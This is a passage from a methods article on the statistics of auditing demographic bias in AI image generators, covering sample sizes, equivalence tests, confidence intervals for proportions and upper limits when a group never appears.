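From this, Ding and colleagues conclude that the portraits communicate bias as effectively as the table. The time saving is clear, but the claim of equal effectiveness is less certain, because they could easily have missed a small advantage for either format. They used a strict significance cut-off of 1%. If the participants were divided evenly, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary) would be significant about 80% of the time, and a difference of 0.2 only about 20% of the time.

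The larger problem for an auditor is that a median portrait doesn't show what share of the images are of men. Suppose a pixel beside the jaw is dark in every image of a woman, because of long hair, and light in every image of a man. The median at that pixel is equally light whether 51% or 99% of the images show men. Real images vary more than this, so the two portraits wouldn't be identical, but nobody could work out either percentage by looking at them. An ordinary average would preserve the share at that pixel as a shade between light and dark. Ding and colleagues chose the median because it gives a sharper picture and is less sensitive to outliers, and they acknowledge that it removes information about spread.

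"Six of 40 portraits" does not mean "15% of the people", because every portrait could look male even if 40% of the people generated for each prompt were women. As in other audits that filter faces, the filtering may also shift the shares, because the model may draw distorted faces more often for some groups. A published portrait is more informative with the counts printed beside it.

### What a quick look is good for

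Phillips, Slepian and Hughes (2018) report, from nine studies, that observers quickly and accurately perceive how much a group varies in race, gender and dominance. This is compatible with the overestimates above, because a person can see that one group is more mixed than another and still give a wrong percentage for both. The average estimates for 5%, 25% and 45% Black faces were about 15%, 43% and 59%, all too high but in the right order. Someone who looks through two large sets of outputs may therefore correctly notice that one is more varied if the difference is big.

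A handful of outputs can also expose an extreme skew. A generator that draws men 99% of the time returns ten men in ten images about 90% of the time, while a balanced generator does so about 0.1% of the time. An auditor who fixed the prompt in advance and gets ten men can reasonably conclude that the generator isn't balanced. But the ten images don't show how extreme the skew is, because a generator that draws women 20% of the time would also return ten men 11% of the time.

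Looking at outputs before the audit starts also helps the auditor define what to count. When Ding and colleagues generated images of receptionists, most of the first ones looked like clip art, and they removed the non-photographic images before making the portrait. An auditor who finds such images in a trial run can decide how to treat them before counting.

A quick look can also suggest a hypothesis, but the outputs that suggested it shouldn't be used to test it. Suppose someone sees four men in a grid, decides to investigate, and generates 16 more images to make 20. They report a skew if at least 15 of the 20 show the same gender. If the generator is balanced, counting the first four men gives a false alarm 10.5% of the time. Replacing those four with new images lowers the rate to 4.1%.

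## Choosing the number of samples

How many outputs an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to claim. With 400 outputs, an auditor can estimate a group's share to within about 5 points but will miss a real 5-point skew about half the time. If the generator is perfectly balanced, the auditor has only about a one-in-four chance of showing that any skew is below 5 points.

The calculations below assume an attribute with two groups, such as perceived men and women, and outputs drawn independently with fresh seeds. They also assume that the auditor fixes the number of samples in advance, because stopping as soon as a result looks significant raises the false alarm rate. The number n counts only usable outputs, so if one image in five shows no single clear face, getting 385 usable images takes about 480 requests.

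### Estimating a share

An auditor who wants to report "38% women, give or take 5 points" can start from the margin of a 95% interval, E = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The auditor doesn't know the share p before sampling, so they plan with p = 0.5, which gives the largest n. Rounding up, the auditor needs 97 outputs for a margin of 10 points, 385 for 5 points, 1,068 for 3 points and 9,604 for 1 point. For 99% confidence, 2.576 replaces 1.96 in the formula, and a margin of 5 points requires 664 outputs instead of 385.

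If a trial run suggests a share far from half, the auditor can plan with that share instead. For a share of 10%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires only 139 outputs, but the interval would run from 5% to 15%, which is too wide for most purposes. Narrowing the margin to 1 point requires 3,458 outputs. For small groups, it makes more sense to choose the margin as a fraction of the expected share.

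The formula approximates the estimate's distribution as normal. By NIST's rule of thumb, a test based on this approximation is acceptable if the auditor expects at least five outputs in each group. That means a sample of at least 50 outputs for a 10% group and 500 for a 1% group.

Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true value by E or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nE²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2E²), or 738 outputs for a margin of 5 points. This is nearly twice as many as before, but the guarantee holds for every share and every sample size. It also covers scores other than 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimated probability that a face is a woman's.

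For a plain count near 50%, the extra outputs bring little benefit. With 385 outputs from a balanced generator, the estimate is within 5 points of the truth 94.7% of the time, so the approximation is already very good. With 738 outputs, it is that close about 99.3% of the time, which is more than the auditor asked for.

Bounds of this kind can make a dataset look too small when it is large enough. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) uses a related bound, Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance of the scores. Its example is a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 points more accurate on sentences with stereotypical gender roles. By this bound, claiming bias with 95% confidence would take at least 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose. However, the calculation assumes the largest possible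 variance, which would occur only if the program got every sentence wrong. If the program gets about half of them right, an ordinary 95% interval around a five-point gap excludes zero with about 1,540 sentences, fewer than half of the 3,160 in WinoBias.

### Detecting a skew from equal shares

An auditor testing for a skew reports one if the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For a balanced generator the standard error is 0.5/√n, so the upper cut-off is 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n. If the true share is actually p₁, the estimates scatter around p₁ with a standard error of √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n). A power of 80% means that 80% of these estimates land above the cut-off. For a normal distribution, this happens when the cut-off lies 0.84 standard errors below p₁. The skew δ = p₁ − 0.5 has to cover both distances:

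δ = 1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / δ )²

NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives the same formula for factory defects, with any reference share p₀ in place of 50%. The first 0.5 then becomes √(p₀(1 − p₀)), and δ is the distance from p₀.

The auditor needs 20 outputs if the true share is 80%, 47 if it is 70%, 194 if it is 60%, 783 if it is 55% and 4,904 if it is 52%. The numerator rises only from 1.32 to 1.40 across these cases, so nearly all of the increase comes from δ². Halving the skew roughly quadruples the number of outputs needed. For small skews, n is about 2/δ².

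Small skews take many samples to detect because random variation can hide them. In 100 outputs, a generator that produces 52% women will average two more women than a balanced one, but chance typically moves the count by five. In 4,904 outputs, the average excess is 98 women, and chance typically moves the count by 35. The excess grows in proportion to the number of outputs, n, while the variation due to chance grows only with √n. The auditor needs enough outputs for the excess to be about 2.8 times that variation.

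An auditor who chooses 385 outputs to get a margin of 5 points has only about 50% power to detect a five-point skew. At that sample size, the cut-off for significance is almost exactly 55%, and a generator with a true share of 55% produces estimates above and below the cut-off about equally often.

A test with 80% power misses one real skew in five. Replacing 0.84 with 1.28 raises the power to 90%, but increases the number of outputs needed from 194 to 259 for a true share of 60%, and from 783 to 1,047 for 55%.

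A skew of a given size in percentage points takes fewer outputs to detect when the shares are far from 50%. If women make up 15% of a profession in workforce statistics but 10% of the generator's outputs, detecting the five-point gap takes 363 outputs, less than half of the 783 needed for the same gap near 50%.

An exact test works with whole numbers of people, so its power differs slightly from the formula's. With 194 outputs and a true share of 60%, the exact binomial test has about 76% power. NIST cites a recommended correction that adds 1/δ to the formula's result, which gives 204 outputs here and raises the power to 80%.

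Adding outputs can reduce the test's power. The documentation of SAS, a statistics program, calls this the "sawtooth" phenomenon. With 20 outputs, an auditor reports a skew if at least 15 show the same gender. If the generator produces 80% men, the auditor will report a skew 80.4% of the time. With 21 outputs, the auditor has to raise the cut-off to 16 to keep the false alarm rate below 5%, and the power falls to 76.9%. The effect matters mainly for small samples.

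When the budget fixes the number of outputs, the auditor can calculate the smallest skew that the test could detect. Miller advises people who test language models to do this before deciding whether a test is worth running. For a skew from 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 1.4/√n, where n is the number of outputs. That is 14 percentage points with 100 outputs and about 20 with 50.

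*Newer Is Not Fairer* shows the limits of using 100 images. It tests four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with 100 images for each of the 80 combinations. In 16 combinations, the share of men was within 9.8 points of 50%, and the paper treats these results as indicative only. That caution is justified because even 100 independent draws miss a ten-point skew more than half the time, so some of the 16 could have a skew that large.

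### Comparing two generators

A comparison of two generators adds the variances of both estimates, so each generator needs about twice as many outputs as a test against a fixed reference. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample size calculations, covers the case of two proportions. With p̄ for the average of the two shares, the standard formula for the number of outputs from each generator is

n = ( (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂) )²

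Distinguishing a 50% share from a 55% share takes 1,565 outputs from each generator, or 3,130 in total, four times as many as testing one generator against equal shares. For 50% against 60%, the formula gives 388 outputs per generator. The table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* lists 389 for the same case and 201 for 10% against 20%.

*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best way to split a sample between two groups is in proportion to each group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The tutorial is about classifiers that treat groups of people differently, but the same mathematics applies to two generators. In practice, the gain over an even split is small. If one generator draws 50% women and the other 10%, the best split takes 62.5% of the outputs from the first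 generator and needs about 6% fewer outputs in total.

Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether someone has a high income. In US survey data, it gave a positive prediction to 34.8% of Black people and 44.0% of white people, and detecting a gap of that size takes 855 people in total. Comparing two generators that depict women in 34.8% and 44.0% of their outputs would take the same total number of outputs. The figure of 855 is somewhat higher than necessary, because they define a one-sided test but use the two-sided critical value of 1.96. With the one-sided value, 1.645, about 670 would be enough. For another measure in the same example, the gap was only 0.003, and the required sample was 846,671. Singh and colleagues say these figures are all rough approximations, because they depend on shares that the auditor has to guess or estimate from a trial run.

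Rules of thumb from other kinds of AI testing can be far too low for demographic audits. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two language models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. The calculation assumes that both models answer the same questions, that their scores are correlated, and that a model's score on a question does not vary randomly from one answer to the next. Two generators that each return a man or a woman at random for the same prompt have much more variation, so telling a 50% share of women from a 53% share takes about 4,350 outputs from each.

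Pairing can reduce the number of samples needed when the design allows it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares language models' decisions on pairs of inputs that differ in a concept such as gender or race, and reports the smallest effect it could detect with 80% power. Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence, so the many pairs with the same decision add no noise. With 766 to 2,500 pairs, the audit found 52 effects averaging 3.4 points, but the 95% interval included zero for 17 of them. Outputs from two generators given the same prompt with fresh seeds have no natural pairing, so comparing them requires the larger sample sizes for unpaired tests.

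### Showing that a generator is balanced enough

A non-significant result does not prove that a generator is balanced, especially when the audit is small. With 20 images, a generator that produces 60% men passes the test 87% of the time.

*Statistics notes* (1995), a short article in a medical journal, describes the same mistake in a clinical trial. The trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although the planning calculation had called for 1,800. It had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference the investigators considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

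Equivalence testing lets an auditor show that any skew is smaller than a tolerance chosen in advance, although no finite sample can prove that a share is exactly 50%. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a procedure with two one-sided tests. For a tolerance of 5 points, the first test assumes that the share is 45% or less, and the second that it is 55% or more. If the auditor can reject both assumptions at the 5% level, they can conclude that the share lies between 45% and 55%. Under this procedure, a developer who claims balance has to demonstrate it, and drawing fewer samples makes that harder.

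A confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that passing both tests is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the tolerance. The level is 90% because each test leaves 5% outside the interval on one side. *Combining difference and equivalence test results in spatial maps* applies the rule to a single sample and a fixed value, as an auditor would when testing one generator against equal shares.

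The sample size follows from the interval. Its margin is 1.645 standard errors, so the estimate has to be at least that far inside the tolerance. If the generator is exactly balanced, 80% of estimates fall within 1.28 standard errors of 50%. The tolerance Δ therefore has to equal 1.645 + 1.28 standard errors, which gives

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.25 / Δ²

For a tolerance of 5 points, that is about 860 outputs. For 10 points it is 215. Showing that two generators differ by less than 5 points takes about 1,713 outputs from each, according to Lakens' table. (The table expresses the tolerance in standard deviations. A score of 0 or 1 with a share of 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so 5 points is 0.1 of one.)

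These numbers are too low for most generators, because they assume exact balance. If the true share is 52%, a test with 860 outputs shows balance to within 5 points only about 54% of the time, and raising that to 80% takes about 1,700 outputs. If the true share is 54%, reaching 80% takes more than 15,000. With fewer than about 270 outputs, the test can't succeed even if the sample splits evenly, because the 90% interval around 50% extends past the 5-point tolerance.

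Lakens points out that using both kinds of test leads to four possible results. With a tolerance of 5 points, they could look like this:

- 510 women in 1,000 outputs: no significant skew, and any skew is within the tolerance.
- 540 women in 1,000 outputs: a significant skew, which may or may not exceed the tolerance, since the 90% interval runs from 51.4% to 56.6%.
- 5,200 women in 10,000 outputs: a significant skew that is nevertheless within the tolerance.
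- 57 women in 100 outputs: neither a significant skew nor evidence of balance.

An auditor who runs only the ordinary test can't tell the first result from the last.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* compares 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2,000 from version 2.1. Men made up 77.0% of the first set and 77.3% of the second. The paper reports a P value of 0.792 and calls the two "statistically indistinguishable". A high P value alone is weak evidence that two shares are alike, but if all the images count as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.9 to +2.5 points, so the overall shares are equivalent to within 3 points. This equivalence does not extend to individual occupations, whose average distance from 50% rose from 28.9 to 31.5 points between the two versions.

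*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) lists other methods, including likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two specific assumptions. Suppose an audit finds 50 women in 100 outputs. If the true share of women is 50%, that result is 7.7 times as probable as it would be with a share of 60%, but only 1.7 times as probable as with a share of 55%. An even split in 100 outputs is therefore fair evidence against a ten-point skew but almost none against a five-point skew.

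### Finding a rare group

Sometimes an auditor only wants to know whether a group ever appears. If its share is p, the probability that n independent outputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one appearance, this has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

It takes 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a group with a 1% share at least once. A 10% group takes 29 outputs and a 0.1% group takes 2,995. For rare groups, the number of outputs n is close to 3/p, where p is the group's share, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons the reverse of this rule, an upper limit of 3/n on the risk of a complication that hasn't occurred in n patients.

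Seeing a group once is weak evidence of how common it is. A 1% group appears three times on average in 299 outputs, but the count can easily be one or six. Estimating its share to within half a percentage point takes about 1,520 outputs. A single appearance could also be a labelling mistake.

### What size of skew matters

The table gives the number of outputs needed for each aim. Depending on the aim, s is the margin, the skew, the difference, the tolerance or the rare group's share. The first four rows are for shares at or near 50%. The rows for testing and comparison assume 80% power.

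| Aim | Rough formula | s = 10 points | s = 5 points | s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a share to within s | 0.96/s² | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| Detect a skew of s from equal shares | 2/s² | 194 | 783 | 4,904 |
| Tell apart two generators that differ by s (outputs from each) | 4/s² | 388 | 1,565 | 9,807 |
| Show that an exactly balanced generator is within s of equal shares | 2.1/s² | 215 | 857 | 5,353 |
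| See a group with share s at least once (95% chance) | 3/s | 29 | 59 | 149 |

Choosing a column requires a judgement about harm. Tomek and colleagues write that no universal rule sets the smallest difference that matters, because it depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result. They ask researchers to state and justify the value so that others can openly disagree with it.

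Setting the tolerance at the smallest effect that the sample can reliably test would be a bad rule for audits, although Lakens suggests it for psychologists who have no theoretical or practical reason to prefer a particular tolerance. With 100 outputs, the tolerance would be almost 15 points, and a generator that draws 60% men would count as acceptable because the auditor had a small budget.

*Statistics notes*, in its discussion of public health risks, offers a better starting point, which is to consider how serious the suspected effect is and how many people it reaches. If 48% of the doctors a generator draws are women, a million pictures of doctors will show 20,000 fewer women than an even split would. No single user would notice this. Whether it matters depends on where the pictures are used, and a publisher of school textbooks might reasonably set a stricter tolerance than someone illustrating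 a private newsletter.

The size of the group also matters, because a loss of 2 percentage points is a larger share of a small group. A drop from 50% to 48% removes one in 25 of the group's members from the pictures, and a drop from 4% to 2% removes half. An auditor who sets the same tolerance in points for every group therefore gives the smallest groups the least protection.

Standard labels for effect sizes cannot replace this judgement. In its side comparison of five occupations, *Newer Is Not Fairer* found 84.5% men in images from the Stable Diffusion models and 68.5% in images from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. It describes the practical effect as small because Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.080. Yet the share of women was about twice as high in the GPT-image-1 images, 31.5% against 15.5%. V is low partly because GPT-image-1 contributed only 100 images. With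 equal numbers of images from both sources, the same percentages would give a V of about 0.19.

Singh and colleagues suggest basing the tolerance on the situation before a system came into use. For an image generator, that could be the skew in the stock photographs it replaces. Testing whether the generator exceeds this level takes more outputs than detecting any skew at all. If the tolerance is 5 points and the true share is 60%, an auditor needs about 606 outputs to show with a one-sided test that the share is above 55%, compared with 194 to show that it differs from 50%.

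## Computing the interval, including for a group never seen

After counting, an auditor needs a range for the group's true share of the generator's outputs. The usual method, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, works well for 800 men in 1,000 images. But the range extends past 100% for eight men in ten images, and has zero width for a group that never appears. Other methods avoid both problems and are no harder to compute with software.

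### Eight men in ten images

Statisticians call the usual method the Wald interval. With p̂ for the observed proportion, it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For eight men in ten images, the standard error is 12.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. The lower end is more misleading because it lies above 50%, so the auditor would report a skew towards men, even though a balanced generator produces a split at least as uneven as 8–2 10.9% of the time.

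The Wald formula is wrong here because it calculates the standard error from the observed proportion instead of the true share. If a generator produces men and women equally often, an estimate from ten images has a standard error of 15.8 points. But if nine of those ten images show men, the formula gives only 9.5 points, so the interval narrows when the estimate is far from the true share.

The Wilson interval corrects this by calculating the standard error separately for each possible share p. It contains every p that satisfies

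|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For eight in ten, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. If the true share were 49%, the standard error would be 15.8 points, and 1.96 standard errors above 49% is 80%, the observed proportion. If the true share were 94.3%, the standard error would be only 7.3 points, and 1.96 of those below 94.3% is again 80%. The interval therefore reaches further down than up. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and for a count of x its solution is

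(x + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √n/(n + 3.84) × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + 0.96/n )

The first term is the centre of the interval, 71.7% here. It is the proportion the auditor would get after adding almost four imaginary images, half of them of men. The Agresti–Coull interval is a shortcut for hand calculation, in which the auditor adds two men and two women to the counts and then uses the Wald formula. The counts become ten men in 14 images, which gives an interval of 48% to 95%.

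The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end, 44%, is the share of men at which eight or more men in ten images would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper end, 97%, is the share at which eight or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each share of men was before the audit. The audit's count then shifts weight towards the shares that make that count most likely. A beta prior makes the calculation easy. Beta(*a*, *b*) acts like an earlier count of *a* men and *b* women, and after *x* men in *n* images it becomes Beta(*x* + *a*, *n* − *x* + *b*). The 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of this distribution at each end. For 8 men in 10 images, Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), which is a common choice when the auditor has no earlier evidence, gives 50% to 96%. A flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which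 treats all shares as equally plausible, gives 48% to 94%.

If the auditor accepts the prior, they can say that the true share has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, which people often wrongly say about confidence intervals. But the prior can have a large effect in a small audit. An auditor who expects near balance might choose Beta(10, 10), as if they had already seen ten men and ten women. With that prior, the interval is 42% to 76% for eight men in ten images, 67% to 82% for 80 in 100, and 77% to 82% for 800 in 1,000.

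| Method | 8 of 10 | 80 of 100 | 800 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55.2–104.8% | 72.2–87.8% | 77.5–82.5% |
| Wilson | 49.0–94.3% | 71.1–86.7% | 77.4–82.4% |
| Agresti–Coull | 47.8–95.1% | 71.0–86.7% | 77.4–82.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 44.4–97.5% | 70.8–87.3% | 77.4–82.4% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys' prior | 49.7–95.6% | 71.4–86.9% | 77.4–82.4% |

With 100 images, the methods' endpoints differ by at most about one and a half percentage points, and with 1,000 by about a tenth of a point. For 62 women in 100 images, the Wald interval is 52.5% to 71.5% and the Wilson interval is 52.2% to 70.9%.

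The size of the smaller group matters more than the total. Roos and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals for their pictures of lawyers and had only 673 images at one setting. If nine of 673 images show the less common gender, the Wald interval for its share is 0.5% to 2.2%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.6% to 2.5%. The upper ends differ by only 0.3 percentage points, but that is noticeable relative to such a small share.

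### How often the intervals contain the true share

A 95% interval should contain the true share in about 95% of repeated audits. The actual percentage, called the coverage, can be calculated exactly for any true share and sample size. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated it for the Wald interval and its main alternatives in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, and found that the Wald interval's coverage is often too low and changes erratically. For a balanced generator, it is 95.1% with 17 images, 90.4% with 18 and still only 91.9% with 40.

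Small changes in the true share can affect coverage as much. With 100 images, the Wald interval's coverage is 95.2% if a group's share is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage drops abruptly because counts are whole numbers. When six of the 100 images show the group, the interval's upper end is 10.65%, so it contains 10.6% but not 10.7%. A generator with a share of about 10.65% produces exactly six such images around 4% of the time, which accounts for the drop.

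For rare groups the problem persists in large samples. If a group's share is 0.5%, coverage is about 94.5% with 591 images and 79.2% with 592. At 592 images, the interval ends just below 0.5% if the group appears once, and has zero width if it never appears. Both intervals miss the true share, and 20% of samples produce one of them.

Brown and colleagues show that textbooks are too lenient when they allow the Wald interval wherever the auditor expects at least five outputs in each group, as they often do. In large samples that meet this rule, the Wald interval's coverage can fall to 87%, compared with a minimum of 93.6% for Wilson's. Asking for 99% confidence doesn't help. With 20 images, the 99% Wald interval's coverage averages 88.3% over all possible shares and never reaches 99%.

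Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are also shorter on average than the Wald interval, except when the share is near 0% or 100%. There, the Wald interval is short because it underestimates the uncertainty.

Wilson's interval also has a weakness when a group appears only once. For one appearance in 1,000 images, the interval starts at about 0.018%. If the true share is slightly lower, the interval misses it whenever the group appears in the sample, so coverage drops to about 84%. Brown and colleagues suggest a lower limit of 0.051/n for a single appearance, or about 0.005% here.

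### Which method to use

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, because the three are similar there and it is the simplest. An auditor using software has little reason to switch methods at 40, and Wilson's interval is a good default at any sample size. In a comment published with the paper, Agresti and Coull prefer Wilson's interval for practical work and their own for teaching.

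The paper calls the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is never below 95% and often well above it. Several statisticians who commented on the paper disagreed. Casella wrote that an interval labelled 95% should achieve 95% coverage. Corcoran and Mehta preferred too much coverage to too little, and pointed to newer exact methods, such as the Blyth–Still–Casella interval, that guarantee 95% coverage with shorter intervals than Clopper–Pearson.

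Brown and colleagues replied that these newer intervals can still be 8% to 10% longer than the Jeffreys or Wilson intervals. Making up the difference would take roughly 17% to 21% more images. They also argued that most statistical models are approximations, so a guarantee based on one is worth less than it seems, although they accepted that the binomial model can be very accurate.

The exact interval's guarantee of at least 95% coverage is useful in an audit with independent random seeds, because the binomial model describes chance error well there. The guarantee doesn't cover labelling mistakes, which can easily be larger than the difference between the two interval methods, so the shorter Wilson interval is better for a routine report. An exact interval is better when the auditor expects a developer or a court to challenge the result, because nobody can then object that its coverage falls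 short of 95%.

A Bayesian interval makes sense when the auditor has relevant earlier evidence, such as an audit of the previous version of the same model. The auditor should state the prior and show the result with at least one other, so readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from the new images. The auditor should also choose the method, Bayesian or not, before seeing the counts, because with a result such as eight men in ten images, the choice can determine whether the audit reports a skew.

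### When no output shows the group

The truncated face generator in the study by Maluleke and colleagues produced no Black faces in 1,000 labelled images. The paper uses Wald intervals for its other percentages. For a count of zero, the Wald formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/1,000) = 0 and an interval from 0% to 0%, which taken literally would imply that the true share is certainly zero. The formula would give the same interval for a sample of one image that did not show a Black face.

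A better limit comes from reversing the calculation for finding a rare group. The auditor rules out every share p for which n independent outputs would all miss the group less than 5% of the time. The largest share that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For small shares, this upper limit is about

p = 3/n

This is the rule of three, the limit that Eypasch and colleagues give surgeons. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. For the truncated generator, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%. The limit rises to about 0.9% if the reported 0% was rounded down from four faces. Both limits are far below the 4% without truncation, so the paper's finding doesn't depend on the faulty interval.

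*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Labelling software classified none of the people in the 1,600 resulting pictures as Black. By the rule of three, the share of Black people is below 3/1,600, or about 0.19%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the pictures are one random sample and that the software made no mistakes.

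| Outputs, none showing the group | Rule of three | Exact 95% upper limit | Upper end of Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 3.6% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

The last column is higher because a Clopper–Pearson interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end. For a two-sided interval, the rule becomes 3.7/n. An auditor who reports a zero in a table with two-sided intervals for other groups should use 3.7/n for consistency.

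An auditor can learn very little about a rare group from the smaller samples in the table. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, the other generator in the audit, produced 38 Black people in 1,600 pictures, or 2.4%. If that is its true share, an auditor who looked at 20 pictures would see no Black people 62% of the time, and one who looked at 100 would see none 9% of the time. An auditor who saw none in 20 pictures therefore couldn't tell which of the two generators had made them. In 1,600 pictures, a generator with a 2.4% share would almost certainly produce at least one Black person.

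The limit of 0.19% for Gemini applies to the average over the four prompts. Each prompt produced only 400 pictures, so the limit for any one of them is 0.75%. The limit is also higher for subgroups. Only 101 of Gemini's 1,600 pictures showed men, and the software classified none of them as Black. The limit on the share of Black people among the men is therefore 3/101, or about 3%, which is 16 times the limit for the whole sample.

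An upper limit is also easy to mistake for an estimate. Zero in 20 pictures gives a limit of 15%, but this doesn't suggest that the group makes up 15% of the people the generator depicts. The drug safety review describes a similar problem in regulatory guidance that uses the rule to sort side effects into frequency categories, which can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. An auditor who ranked generators by their upper limits would favor those with the smallest samples.

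### Zero counts and Bayesian priors

A Bayesian auditor can also put an upper limit on the share of an unseen group, but the choice of prior matters more than usual. After zero appearances in 1,600 images, a flat prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.19%, the same as the rule of three, while Jeffreys' prior gives 0.12%. More images lower both limits but barely change the ratio between them, because the limits stay close to 3/n and 1.9/n for n images. The two priors give different weight to shares very close to zero, and a run of zeros can't show which weighting is right.

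Jeffreys' limit can also be too low. Brown and colleagues found that it makes coverage drop sharply for shares near zero, and suggested using the Clopper–Pearson limit instead. For a group seen zero times in 20 samples, this raises the upper end of the two-sided interval from 11.7% to 16.8%.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that statisticians should use what they already know when the observed count is zero, because priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results. They also warn that a deliberately cautious upper limit can distort later calculations. For example, a publisher who used the 15% limit from 20 images to predict how many members of a group would appear in 1,000 illustrations would expect 150, when the real number could easily be zero.

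Suppose an auditor bases a Beta(1, 40) prior, which has a mean of 2.4%, on GPT Image 1.5. If none of 20 Gemini images shows the group, the upper limit is 4.9%, compared with 13.3% under a flat prior. If none of 1,600 images does, the limit is 0.18%, almost the same as under a flat prior. In the small audit, most of the apparent precision comes from assuming that Gemini resembles GPT Image 1.5. That would be a poor assumption here, since the two also differed greatly in gender.

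### Why "never" is unprovable

No sample can show that a generator never depicts a group. If one picture in 10,000 shows a Black person, a sample of 1,600 pictures has an 85% chance of including none, yet a million pictures will include about 100. When a group never appears, a larger sample lowers the upper limit on its rate but can't bring it to zero. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million pictures with no appearances.

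*Missing data as data* (2022) points out that a count of zero is more informative when the sample covers nearly the whole population. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, at most 1% can have had one. Auditors can't sample anywhere near that share of a generator's outputs. Even for a single prompt and a generator with only 4.3 billion possible seeds, 1,600 pictures cover about four ten-millionths of the possible outputs.

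The same paper says that a count of zero can't be evidence that something doesn't exist, which goes slightly too far. In samples of 1,600, a generator that never draws a group always returns zero, one that draws it 0.1% of the time returns zero in 20% of samples, and one that draws it 1% of the time returns zero in about one sample in ten million. A zero is therefore overwhelming evidence against a share of 1%, modest evidence against 0.1% and almost none against 0.001%.

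The upper limit also depends on how accurately the pictures are labelled. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for an effect before interpreting a zero. If the labelling software recognised only half of the Black people in Gemini's pictures, the upper limit on their true share would double. Before reporting a zero, researchers should therefore check some of the pictures by eye, starting with those that were hardest for the software to classify.

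An auditor could replace "Gemini never draws Black people" with "The software classified none of 1,600 pictures from these four prompts as showing a Black person. If its labels are correct, the average share is below 0.19% with 95% confidence." That limit is low enough to show severe under-representation against almost any reference distribution. A single correctly labelled Black person in the next batch would disprove "never" but would be compatible with the limit.

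## Attributes with several groups, and single-number scores

When an audit sorts people into two groups, one group's share determines the other's. Race, age bands and combinations of attributes involve several shares. An auditor can test them together, compute an interval for each, or combine them into a single score. Scores are popular because they make generators easy to rank, but in a small sample most of them make a balanced generator look skewed.

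### Testing seven groups at once

If outputs are independent and each falls into one of k groups, the counts x₁ to x_k follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two groups. The probability of a particular set of counts is

n! / (x₁! · … · x_k!) · p₁^x₁ · … · p_k^x_k

The count for any single group is still binomial, so the Wilson interval works for it. But the counts have to add up to n, so an excess in one group always comes with a shortfall elsewhere.

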